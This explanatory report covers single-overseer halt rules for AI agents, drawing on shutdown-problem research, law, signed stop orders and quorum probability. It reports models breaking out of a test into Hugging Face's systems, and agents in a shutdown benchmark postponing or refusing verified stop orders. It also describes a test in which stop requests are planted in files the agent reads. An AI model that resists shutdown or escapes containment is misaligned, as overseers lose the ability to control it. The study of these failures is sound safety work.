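# Letting any one overseer halt an AI system

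## What it means to let any one overseer halt an AI

Some AI systems place orders, move money and change files with little supervision. Often several people or bodies have recognized authority to order such a system to stop. These overseers can disagree, and one way to handle this is to let any one of them stop the system without anyone else's consent.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI agent to buy medicines and route deliveries between the hospitals. Five people can order it to stop: the chief pharmacist, a finance officer, the head of IT, an engineer at the company that sold the system, and an inspector from the health regulator. One night the agent starts buying large amounts of a sedative. The pharmacist can find no clinical reason for the purchases and orders a halt. The other four look at the same records, think the purchases are a sensible response to a coming shortage, and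 want the agent to continue. If the hospitals have adopted the single-overseer rule, the agent stops. The pharmacist does not have to persuade anyone first, and the others' objections do not override the order.

An overseer can halt an AI system by pausing it, which preserves its state so that it can resume, or by terminating it, such as by deleting the model or its working state, which is hard or impossible to undo. The unqualified rule covers both, though the four colleagues have to accept much less with a pause than with a termination.

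In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) treats such disputes as questions of "interruption authority", meaning who may stop what, under what conditions, and against whose objection. A roughly similar dispute arose in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic objected that the government had shown no harm, but it withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The case is only loosely comparable to the hospital case, since the order restricted access to a service and did not halt one running agent, but in both cases one body's order to stop took effect over another's wish to continue.

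### The shutdown problem and its one human

Technical research on stopping AI systems has mostly dealt with a different difficulty, the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that stops when told to but is otherwise useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a leading version by Elliott Thornley, which calls for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A machine that does nothing easily meets the first two conditions. Adding the third makes the problem hard, because an agent that can achieve more while running has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. Thornley and others have proved theorems about when that reason prevails. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or provoke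 them.

The usual statements of the problem assume one button and a single human decision about whether to press it. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, wrote of an agent that tolerates its "programmers" when they try to turn it off, but none of their conditions covers the case where one programmer wants to turn it off and another objects. Thorstad replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request" and says the agent must comply when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He leaves open who makes the request.

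The assumption is easiest to see in formal work. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a shutdown problem as a chain of five variables:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is a first decision by the AI, which may influence what the human asks for. H is the human's request, with H = 0 for "shut down". D₂ is the AI's decision in response, S records whether the system has in fact shut down, and U is the human's utility, a number for how good the result is. The chain has only one H, so to fit in five overseers, a designer would need five requests, H₁ to H₅, and a formula for merging them. Under the single-overseer rule, the formula is H = min(H₁, …, H₅), which drops to 0 as soon as any one overseer asks for shutdown. If all five had to agree, it would be H = max(H₁, …, H₅), which stays at 1 until all five have asked. An AI that obeys H perfectly will work with either formula, so solving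 the shutdown problem does not settle whose order counts, and a single U does not help when the overseers disagree about what a good result would be.

### Counting orders

A k-of-n rule halts the system once k of its n overseers order a halt. The single-overseer rule is the case k = 1, and unanimity is the case k = n. A majority rule sets k to the smallest whole number above n/2, which is three when there are five overseers. When n = 1 all of these rules are the same, so the choice among them has not come up in work that assumes one human.

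Suppose an AI system has n overseers and halts if at least k of them order it to. It keeps running only if at most k − 1 have ordered a halt, which means at least n − k + 1 have not. When k = 1, that number is n, so letting any one overseer halt the system is the same as requiring all of them to tolerate its continuing.

| Rule, with five overseers | Orders needed to halt | Overseers who must tolerate continuing | Hospital case |
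|---|---|---|---|
| Single-overseer | 1 | 5 | Agent halts |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | Agent continues |
| Majority | 3 | 3 | Agent continues |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | Agent continues |

The same rule can sound wrong or right depending on how it is described. Letting one dissenter overrule four colleagues sounds like an abuse, but refusing to run a powerful system over the objection of someone charged with overseeing it sounds like ordinary prudence. Anyone who rejects the first description and accepts the second has contradicted themselves, so a serious argument for or against the rule has to rest on its consequences. Majority rule also favors letting the system run when the number of overseers is even. With four overseers, three must order a halt to stop the system, so a tie leaves it running.

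Tolerating an AI's continued operation is weaker than approving it. An overseer who is asleep, on leave or looking at another screen still tolerates it, because she has not ordered a halt. The single-overseer rule gives each overseer a veto but does not require anyone to watch.

A familiar example outside AI is the stop button beside an escalator, which anyone present may press. This is a 1-of-n rule, where n is the number of people present. According to Perez, the rule suits escalators because the hazard is visible, spotting it takes no expertise, and stopping is generally safe. AI systems may lack all of these features, so we can't conclude that the rule would work for an AI just because it works for escalators.

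### Consensus or unilateral authority

Critch and Krueger (2020) are among the few AI researchers to ask directly how many overseers should have to agree to shut down an AI system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of research directions, they consider a single system that serves a committee or a diverse group. They assume that the overseers should keep some ability to shut it down if the ordinary ways of understanding and instructing it begin to fail. They suggest that shutting down some systems should perhaps require full consensus, while for others every stakeholder should perhaps have the authority to order a shutdown alone. These are the two ends of the k-of-n family (k = n and k = 1). Critch and Krueger do not choose between them or name any feature of a system that would determine which to use.

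Two rival laboratories might share control because each worries about the risks the other might take with a new technology. Each could grant the other some direct control over its own use of that technology. One simple mechanism is a computer that will not execute until several users have entered passwords. This is the single-overseer rule expressed as a requirement that every user agree to continue, since any user who withholds a password keeps the machine idle. If the machine requires passwords only at the start, however, each user can veto starting but not continuing. A veto over continuing requires the machine to keep requesting passwords as it runs. Another possibility is to divide the system physically among different stakeholders, so that a holder could stop it by withdrawing an essential part.

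Critch and Krueger also compare the rule to how hiring committees work. A company typically rejects a candidate when one committee member is strongly enough opposed, partly because a strong objection from one representative member may point to a wider problem. The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because the committee rejects someone who has not started work and on whom nobody yet depends, whereas the pharmacist stops an agent in the middle of its deliveries. The committee also considers how strongly its member objects, which a halt order does not show. Critch and Krueger warn that where doubt about a system is widespread, stakeholders might stop it so often that it becomes useless, and that a malicious actor could abuse the power to threaten a shutdown.

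### Why the rule must name the action

Letting any one overseer act alone can be cautious or reckless, depending on what that person is allowed to do. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing legal and organizational limits on AI agents while they run, distinguishes two ways to combine the authority of several principals, the people on whose behalf an agent acts. Under all-of authority, an action needs the authority of every relevant principal, and none of them may have revoked it. For example, a purchase may need approval from the requester, a manager and the finance department. Under any-of authority, one qualified principal is enough, as when any senior clinician can authorize an exception in an emergency.

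Besanson makes all-of the default and calls it unsafe for a system to silently switch to any-of, because the agent would then carry out actions without the full authority they need. This is plainly right for purchases. If any one of the hospital's five overseers could approve the sedative order, the agent would need only one lenient overseer, and each overseer added would make it easier to find one.

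Requiring all overseers to agree is cautious for other actions, but it is the least cautious rule for halting. A system that any one overseer can halt stops at the first alarm, whereas one that needs unanimous agreement runs until the last overseer is persuaded. A designer who copied Besanson's cautious default and listed "halt" as one more action would therefore have chosen the wrong rule for halting. Making the whole system "any-of" isn't cautious either, because any one overseer could then authorize an action. The cautious combination is all-of for acting and any-of for stopping. These rules are consistent because, if continuing to run is itself an action that needs the unrevoked authority of all five overseers, one revocation ends it.

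Besanson's remedy is for designers to declare the composition for each class of action and, wherever they choose any-of, say who qualifies. In the hospital, buying controlled drugs might need both the pharmacist and the finance officer, while any of the five could pause the agent. Deleting the agent is a harder case because it stops the agent irreversibly, and a hospital could reasonably require several signatures for it. Besanson argues for declared rules on the grounds that they keep decisions open to audit. The paper's simulations compare ways of enforcing limits on a purchasing agent and do not vary how many principals must consent.

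### When a later order contradicts the halt

A rule that only counts orders also ignores when they arrive. With one person in charge, a machine can sensibly follow the latest instruction, because someone who asks for dinner at seven and later says eight has changed her mind. But if the hospital's agent treats its five overseers the same way, a colleague can cancel the pharmacist's halt by typing "continue" a second later, even though the pharmacist hasn't changed her mind.

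The fault in a machine that follows the latest command is that its action depends on who spoke last. For example, five overseers might say in turn whether they want action A or action B, with four of them wanting A. If the dissenter speaks last, the machine does B. If the dissenter speaks first, it does A, even though the overseers' opinions are the same in both cases.

One repair is to treat the five statements as votes in a single decision and ignore their order. Majority rule then gives A for both sequences. If A means "continue" and B means "halt", the single-overseer rule gives a halt for both. An overseer no longer has to speak last for a halt order to take effect. The system can also halt at the first such order without waiting for the remaining votes, whereas under majority rule it would have to wait for the third halt order.

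This works within one round of orders but fails in the next. Ten minutes later the four colleagues say "continue" again, while the pharmacist, on the phone with a supplier, says nothing. If each round replaces the one before, no halt order remains and the agent goes back to buying sedatives. The single-overseer rule therefore needs a second clause to prevent any colleague from cancelling a halt. Once an overseer orders a halt, the system must stay halted, however many overseers later order it to continue, until a restart rule is satisfied. The restart rule specifies who must agree, and on what evidence, before the system runs again.

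Engineers already build machinery in which a stop command takes precedence. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, requires that a single human action start the stop, which "shall override all other functions" (quoted in Perez). Some formal models of AI shutdown get the same effect by making halts permanent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models one human and one AI assistant in a game of several rounds. The move OFF leads to an absorbing state, which play never leaves, so no later ON can cancel it. Because every halt in such a model is a termination, a designer who wants overseers to be able to pause the system has to specify separately that halts take precedence.

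Besanson holds that when one principal approves an action and another vetoes it, designers should either settle the conflict in advance, in the specification, or have the system escalate it to a human. Language models should not negotiate an answer as they go, because nobody could audit the result. Giving halts precedence settles the conflict in advance. Escalating without halting first would be a poor substitute, since the agent would keep buying until a manager read the message.

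### Prior approval and sole authority

A hospital could instead require a human to approve each purchase before the agent makes it. The agent would then wait if nobody answered, whereas under the single-overseer rule it carries on unless an overseer halts it. Perez describes a range of autonomy, from tools that only propose actions for a human to approve to systems that run continuously unless a human overrides them. The single-overseer rule is meant for the upper end of that range, where nobody could read every action in time.

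Requiring approval and letting an overseer halt the system are easy to confuse, and Nayebi's game combines them. The human can reply ON or OFF only when the assistant has chosen to wait for approval, and OFF both refuses the proposed action and shuts the assistant down. Nayebi therefore gives the assistant its most heavily weighted reward for waiting. Under the single-overseer rule, an overseer can halt the system whether or not it has asked her anything. A hospital could use both arrangements, requiring approval for controlled drugs and letting any overseer halt the whole system at any time.

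Giving one overseer sole authority to halt the system is a different arrangement. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to guarantee any employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. As Perez points out, the person who sees the hazard and the person entitled to act on it may then be different people. If the hospital's head of IT held sole authority over the purchasing agent, the pharmacist could only recommend a halt. The head of IT could also keep the agent running against the wishes of the other four. Nobody has that power under the single-overseer rule, because any other overseer could halt the agent. And if the head of IT were asleep that night, no one could halt the agent, whereas under the single-overseer rule only one of the five needs to be awake.

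## Who counts as an authorized overseer

In the hospital example, five people already had recognized authority to stop the purchasing agent. Deciding who should be on such a list is a separate problem. The single-overseer rule lets each person on the list stop the system alone, and everyone else can only ask for it to be stopped. The usual candidates are the developer's staff, the company that deploys the system, its users, outside evaluators and regulators.

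### What each candidate can see and stop

Perez lists six sites where someone could halt an AI agent. The model's provider controls the model itself and the servers it runs on. The company deploying the agent typically controls its access to tools, and either that company or a cloud operator controls the server running the agent's program. Chip makers or regulators have some control over the processors, and a utility or data center controls the power. A halt at one site can leave the others running. If the hospital's head of IT shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again on another machine. If the provider stops the model from answering, orders the agent has already issued may still go through.

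No candidate reaches all six sites, and the people who notice a problem first are often unable to stop it.

| Candidate | What they can see | What they can stop | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Test results and the model itself, but little of each customer's business | The model, for every customer | An employer that profits while the model runs |
| Deploying company | The agent's effects on its own operations, but not the inside of the model | Its own use of the system | Its customers and its own regulators |
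| User | One task or conversation | At most their own session | Usually nobody, unless they work for the deployer |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer lets them test | Nothing, unless a contract or law says otherwise | Whoever engaged them |
| Regulator | Mostly what companies report | Sales or a service, and rarely the running system | Courts and the legislature |

Developers know the most about what a model can do, because they design the tests and interpret the results. They also have legal, financial and reputational reasons to keep it running, so an employee who halts it may be acting against her employer's interests. California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain catastrophic risks. As Perez describes them, these laws protect staff who report a danger but do not give them authority to stop the system.

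Banks, hospitals and airlines run into AI failures before the model's provider does, but they cannot inspect the model. Perez compares them with an airline flying aircraft it did not build. The airline can challenge the manufacturer because it has its own engineers and flight data, and there is also an independent investigator. A hospital using an AI agent has no comparable support. It can suspend its own use but has no say in whether the same system keeps running at other hospitals.

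Users have the weakest position. Under the EU AI Act, they can complain to a national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none requires the operator to end a conversation with a user in crisis. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not become law, would have silenced a chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill defined the moderator as an employee or agent of the operator, so the operator would still have controlled the decision to resume.

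Outside evaluators gained prominence in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing them inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and OpenAI committed to the evaluators. Perez mentions no power for them to stop anything. He reads the proposal as addressing the pace of development and leaving open how anyone would stop a system already in operation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed later that month, recommends an independent auditor or evaluator but does not mention halting a system. On this account, embedded evaluators are well placed to observe a system but are not yet overseers.

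Regulators depend largely on what the provider tells them and are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models themselves. They can still be authorized overseers, because the person who orders a halt does not have to carry it out. Perez proposes that the law require whoever controls each site to maintain the ability to halt the system there and to use it when ordered. The hospital's inspector could then be an effective overseer without operating the server.

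### What the law provides

Under the EU AI Act, the company using a high-risk AI system (the deployer) assigns the people who oversee it. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that these overseers can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to suspend its use of the system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions for use. The provider writes those instructions, and Perez points out that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding the risks.

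No public authority can stop an AI system directly, but national authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall one. The European Commission can do the same for a general-purpose model, and a provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly concern whether a product stays on the market, though the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that is already in use.

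The Act therefore divides the power to halt among the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the market surveillance authority. It coordinates them only by requiring them to notify one another, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its legal provider, even if the original company still runs the underlying model. The duty to act can then fall on the company less able to stop the system.

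Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and some of the forty are not yet in force. Of the seven, only three concern a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and an older Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four, from California, China and Korea, apply to a service or its use. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

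Perez concludes that provisions for halting AI systems rarely specify in enough detail who may stop a system and when. None fully explains how several parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when the system may resume. His criticism applies less to Vietnam, where developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with measures that can include suspending the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

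Korea's older statute comes close to a single-overseer rule for public bodies. The head of any central administrative agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and nothing specifies which agency acts or which company carries out the order. A designer who adopts the single-overseer rule therefore has to name who must receive and carry out each overseer's orders.

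The United States has no federal statute for stopping AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would not need those officials' consent and so would hold the power alone. The company could still stop its own system, so either the Secretary or the company could halt it.

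The Secretary's power would be narrow. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that it would apply after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming.

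Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with cyber intrusions. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is the more serious objection to naming the Secretary as an overseer, because an official who acts only after a reported disaster adds little protection against the first one. As of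 November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Who had authority over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government had no such statute when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on June 9, had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also describes the order as an export control that temporarily blocked access.

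The parties disagreed about the danger. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities.

They also disagreed about how the government could exercise its authority. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, did not specify who could order a halt and stated explicitly that it did not authorize mandatory approval before release. Nobody had settled in advance whether the Commerce Department was an overseer of these models or what it would have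 to show to halt them.

Anthropic controlled access to the models and could not cut off foreign nationals alone, so it cut off everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. In the same period, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, although the government's leverage in that case rested on voluntary agreements. A government body can evidently act as an overseer without any law naming it as one. Naming that body beforehand would have settled whether the models should stay offline during the dispute, though not whether they were dangerous.

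### What developers tell their models

A model may also have to decide whether a message telling it to stop comes from someone it should obey. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which plays a central part in training Anthropic's Claude models, lists three kinds of principal, whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. If Anthropic wants to pause Claude or stop an action, Claude should comply even if it disagrees, and say that it disagrees. Askell and colleagues argue that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that the ability to pause a model is an important safety mechanism.

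The arrangement is a hierarchy, unlike the single-overseer rule. Claude should not undermine the ability of legitimate principals to shut it down "as allowed given their role", but where principals conflict over safety, Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say. A regulator is not a principal and acts through Anthropic, whose decisions must take account of the law. An individual Anthropic employee does not automatically count as Anthropic. If a group inside the company bypassed its official processes, Claude would no longer owe them support in overseeing and correcting it. Operators can raise Claude's trust in users, so a hospital could instruct a Claude-based agent to accept a stop from any of its five overseers.

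Claude should assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic and should be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. It should also treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not commands. But Askell and colleagues let Claude be less wary when an unverified message asks it to be more cautious, as when a message claiming to come from the operator asks it not to swear. The sender's identity hardly matters in that case, because Claude would honor the same request from an ordinary user.

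A stop request seems to fit the same reasoning, since stopping usually looks cautious. But elsewhere Askell and colleagues warn that abandoning a task midway can cause more harm than finishing it or never starting. Both passages apply to an unverified stop request in the middle of a hospital delivery, and they support different responses. The model has to use its judgment, which an overseer giving an emergency order would prefer to avoid.

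Companies' safety policies do not fill the gap. Perez found that the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding development or deployment, but none provides for interrupting a model already in use. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt development at the highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, but continued development.

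### Signed stop orders

A digital signature lets a machine check where an order came from. The overseer signs the order with a private key that only she holds, and software uses the matching public key to confirm that her key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in a test of whether AI agents stop when told to.

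The experiment used recorded sessions of an agent working on a programming task. Each was cut off partway, and a request to stop was inserted. The agent under test read the session up to that point and had to respond. Its instructions identified a trusted operator by a key fingerprint, a short code that identifies a key. The agent could stop, postpone stopping, refuse or ask a separate controller to check the signature. Checking was optional, and a successful check did not itself stop the agent.

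Biyani and colleagues tested whether seven models would stop when asked, using 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are benchmarks of programming and command-line work, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers inserted each of six versions of the request, such as a plain instruction to stop or a warning about a production failure, at ten points in each task or session, giving 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

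The researchers had earlier run the two benchmarks with plain-text requests, without a named operator or any way to check a signature. In another test without signatures, they hid a false stop request in files and query results that the agent would read while working, and the correct response was to keep going.

| Model | Did not stop on Terminal-Bench, signature check available | Did not stop on Terminal-Bench, plain text | Stopped for a planted request |
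|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check the sender, a model that obeys genuine overseers may also obey a stop request planted in a spreadsheet. Gemini stopped for most of the planted requests, while Qwen ignored all of them and nearly half of the genuine ones. Six of the seven models complied more often on Terminal-Bench when they could check a signature. The signature may not account for all of the difference, because the plain-text runs also lacked the instructions that named an operator and listed the available responses, and they used one point in each session, compared with ten in the main tests. The results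 also do not establish that signatures would have protected Gemini from planted requests, because the researchers tested those requests only without signatures.

Agents did not always obey orders they knew were genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the controller had confirmed the signature. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, saying it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. The failures were few, but they are a good reason not to leave the final step to the agent. Perez argues that the agent should not be able to judge whether a valid command binds it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. In the hospital, the controller would hold all five overseers' public keys and cut off the agent's access as soon as it received an order validly signed by any one of them.

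Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer has authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that a system authorized an AI agent to act, but not whether anyone validly granted the agent legal authority. Stop orders have the same problem. If the hospital's finance officer resigns on Friday and her key still works on Monday, the controller will accept her order even though she is no longer an overseer. Somebody has to keep the list of keys up to date, and that person gains power over all the overseers on it.

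### When several overseers are really one

Hospitals, like most organizations, let somebody reset a lost password or replace an expired key. Suppose a hospital lists five overseers, including the head of IT, who can do this for two of the others, the pharmacist and the finance officer. The head of IT can then use or cancel three of the five credentials, their own and those two.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to tell which parties are really separate. They group components and people into trust domains, each of which one party could control or one break-in could compromise entirely. Two nominal key-holders belong to the same domain if they share administration, key ownership or credential recovery. The method lists every route to a given action, including those that use updates, overrides and recovery procedures, and then finds the smallest sets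 of domains that can cause it.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to a security protocol from Havenlon, their employer. The protected action normally requires five trust domains to cooperate, but three are enough if someone uses the procedure for replacing certificates. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the result comes from a model of the protocol, not tests of a working installation. Still, the mechanism is familiar, since anyone who can issue a new credential for an absent colleague can act in that colleague's name.

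The harm from shared credential recovery depends on the rule for halting the agent. If the head of IT can recover the pharmacist's and the finance officer's credentials, a rule requiring three of the hospital's five overseers would let the head of IT issue all three orders alone. Under the single-overseer rule, the head of IT can already halt the agent, so forging a colleague's order would mainly help disguise who is disrupting the system. The greater danger is that a head of IT who wants the agent to keep running could cancel both colleagues' credentials, leaving only the vendor's engineer and the inspector to stop it. Requiring both colleagues to agree to a restart would be just as weak a safeguard, because the head of IT could supply their agreement.

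The vendor could undo the remaining separation. If the controller that checks signatures runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can replace any key or switch the controller off, every halt order depends on the vendor's cooperation. Wu and colleagues judge whether a safeguard is separate by whether another party can change its rules, produce the inputs it accepts, disable it or route around it. Five keys checked by the vendor's controller fail that test. To pass, at least one overseer would need a key that neither the hospital nor the vendor can cancel, and a way to stop the agent without going through the vendor's controller.

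Overseers with separate keys may also still depend on the same information. Wu and colleagues distinguish control over an action from control over the official record of it, and the vendor may control the record even if it loses control over the action. If all five overseers watch the agent through the vendor's log, an omission there misleads all of them. A pharmacist who also receives invoices directly from the suppliers could still notice the sedative orders.

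## Missed halts and false halts under different voting rules

A rule for halting an AI system can fail by leaving the system running when it should stop (a missed halt) or by stopping it when it should keep running (a false halt). Requiring halt orders from fewer overseers makes missed halts rarer and false halts more common. The size of each change depends on how well the overseers judge, and elementary probability is enough to calculate it.

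### Error rates for five overseers

We can classify each day of the hospital purchasing agent's work as dangerous or safe. On a dangerous day, the agent does something that warrants a halt, and each of its n overseers notices and orders one with probability d. On a safe day, each overseer orders a halt by mistake with probability f. We assume for now that the overseers judge independently, so the pharmacist noticing a danger doesn't make the finance officer any more or less likely to notice it.

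Under the single-overseer rule, the agent keeps running through a dangerous day only if all n overseers miss the danger. Each misses it with probability 1 − d, so

P(missed halt on a dangerous day) = (1 − d)ⁿ

On a safe day, the agent escapes a false halt only if nobody raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Therefore

P(false halt on a safe day) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a general k-of-n rule, the probability of a halt is the chance that at least k overseers order one:

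P(halt) = Σ (n choose j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here q equals d on a dangerous day and f on a safe day, and (n choose j) is the number of ways to pick j overseers out of n.

This example uses five overseers with d = 0.6 and f = 0.02, figures chosen only for illustration. Each one alone would miss 40% of dangers and halt the agent on 2% of safe days. The last two columns of the table are based on an assumed 10 dangerous days in every 1,000.

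| Orders needed | Dangers missed | Safe days halted | Missed halts per 1,000 days | False halts per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.1 | 95 |
| 2 of 5 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 of 5 | 31.7% | under 0.01% | 3.2 | 0.08 |
| 4 of 5 | 66.3% | under 0.0001% | 6.6 | almost none |
| 5 of 5 | 92.2% | almost none | 9.2 | almost none |

When any one overseer can halt the agent, the group catches nearly every danger, but it also stops the agent on about one safe day in ten, and false halts outnumber justified ones by almost ten to one. Majority rule almost eliminates false halts but misses almost a third of dangers. Requiring unanimity catches far fewer dangers than one overseer working alone.

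### How costly a missed halt has to be

To choose between the rules, a hospital needs three more quantities: the probability p that a day is dangerous, the loss L from a missed halt, and the cost C of a false halt, which depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. The expected loss per day is then

p × L × P(missed halt) + (1 − p) × C × P(false halt)

Compared with three-of-five, one-of-five reduces the chance of missing a danger by about 0.307 and raises the chance of halting on a safe day by about 0.096. It has the lower expected loss when 0.307pL is greater than 0.096(1 − p)C, or

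L/C > 0.31 × (1 − p)/p

If one day in a hundred is dangerous, the single-overseer rule does better when a missed halt does at least 31 times as much harm as a false one. If one day in a thousand is dangerous, the figure is 312. A dangerous drug purchase could easily do 300 times as much harm as a briefly delayed delivery, so the single-overseer rule often does better in this comparison.

Two-of-five, rather than majority rule, is the closest rival to one-of-five. It eliminates most of the false halts and still catches 91% of dangers. One-of-five has a lower expected loss than two-of-five only when L/C exceeds 1.2(1 − p)/p, which is 119 when one day in a hundred is dangerous and about 1,200 when one in a thousand is. When one day in a hundred is dangerous, two-of-five has the lowest expected loss of all five rules if L/C is between about 1.6 and 119.

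The two rules give different results only when exactly one overseer orders a halt, which happens on 7.7% of dangerous days and 9.2% of safe ones. So if one overseer orders a halt and the other four have checked and found nothing, the probability of danger falls slightly, from 1% before anyone checked to 0.83%. Halting could still be right, but only because the harm would be so great. If two overseers order a halt, the probability is 38%.

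If the other four have not checked, however, their silence carries no information, and the pharmacist's order raises the probability of danger from 1% to 23%. A halt is then worthwhile if L exceeds 3.3 times C. In the original hospital case, the four colleagues had looked at the same records and disagreed with her, which makes her order much weaker evidence than if they had not checked. The single-overseer rule halts the system in both cases.

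### Optimal quorums

Economists have studied the same trade-off in committees that choose investments. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modeled a committee that accepts a project once k of its n members approve it. Members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes approve bad ones. If "accept the project" becomes "halt the system", their model covers overseers too, and j orders justify a halt when

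(d/f)ʲ × ((1 − d)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ʲ > (1 − p)C / (pL)

The left side is the probability of exactly j orders on a dangerous day divided by the probability of exactly j orders on a safe day. The right side shrinks as dangerous days become more common or more harmful. The best k is the smallest j that satisfies the inequality.

Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is optimal when members are equally prone to both errors and the right side equals 1. The best quorum is smaller than a majority if members miss real cases more often than they raise false alarms and the right side is below 1. The example's overseers miss 40% of dangers and raise false alarms on 2% of safe days, so they meet the condition about errors. If one day in a hundred is dangerous, the right side is below 1 when L/C is above 99.

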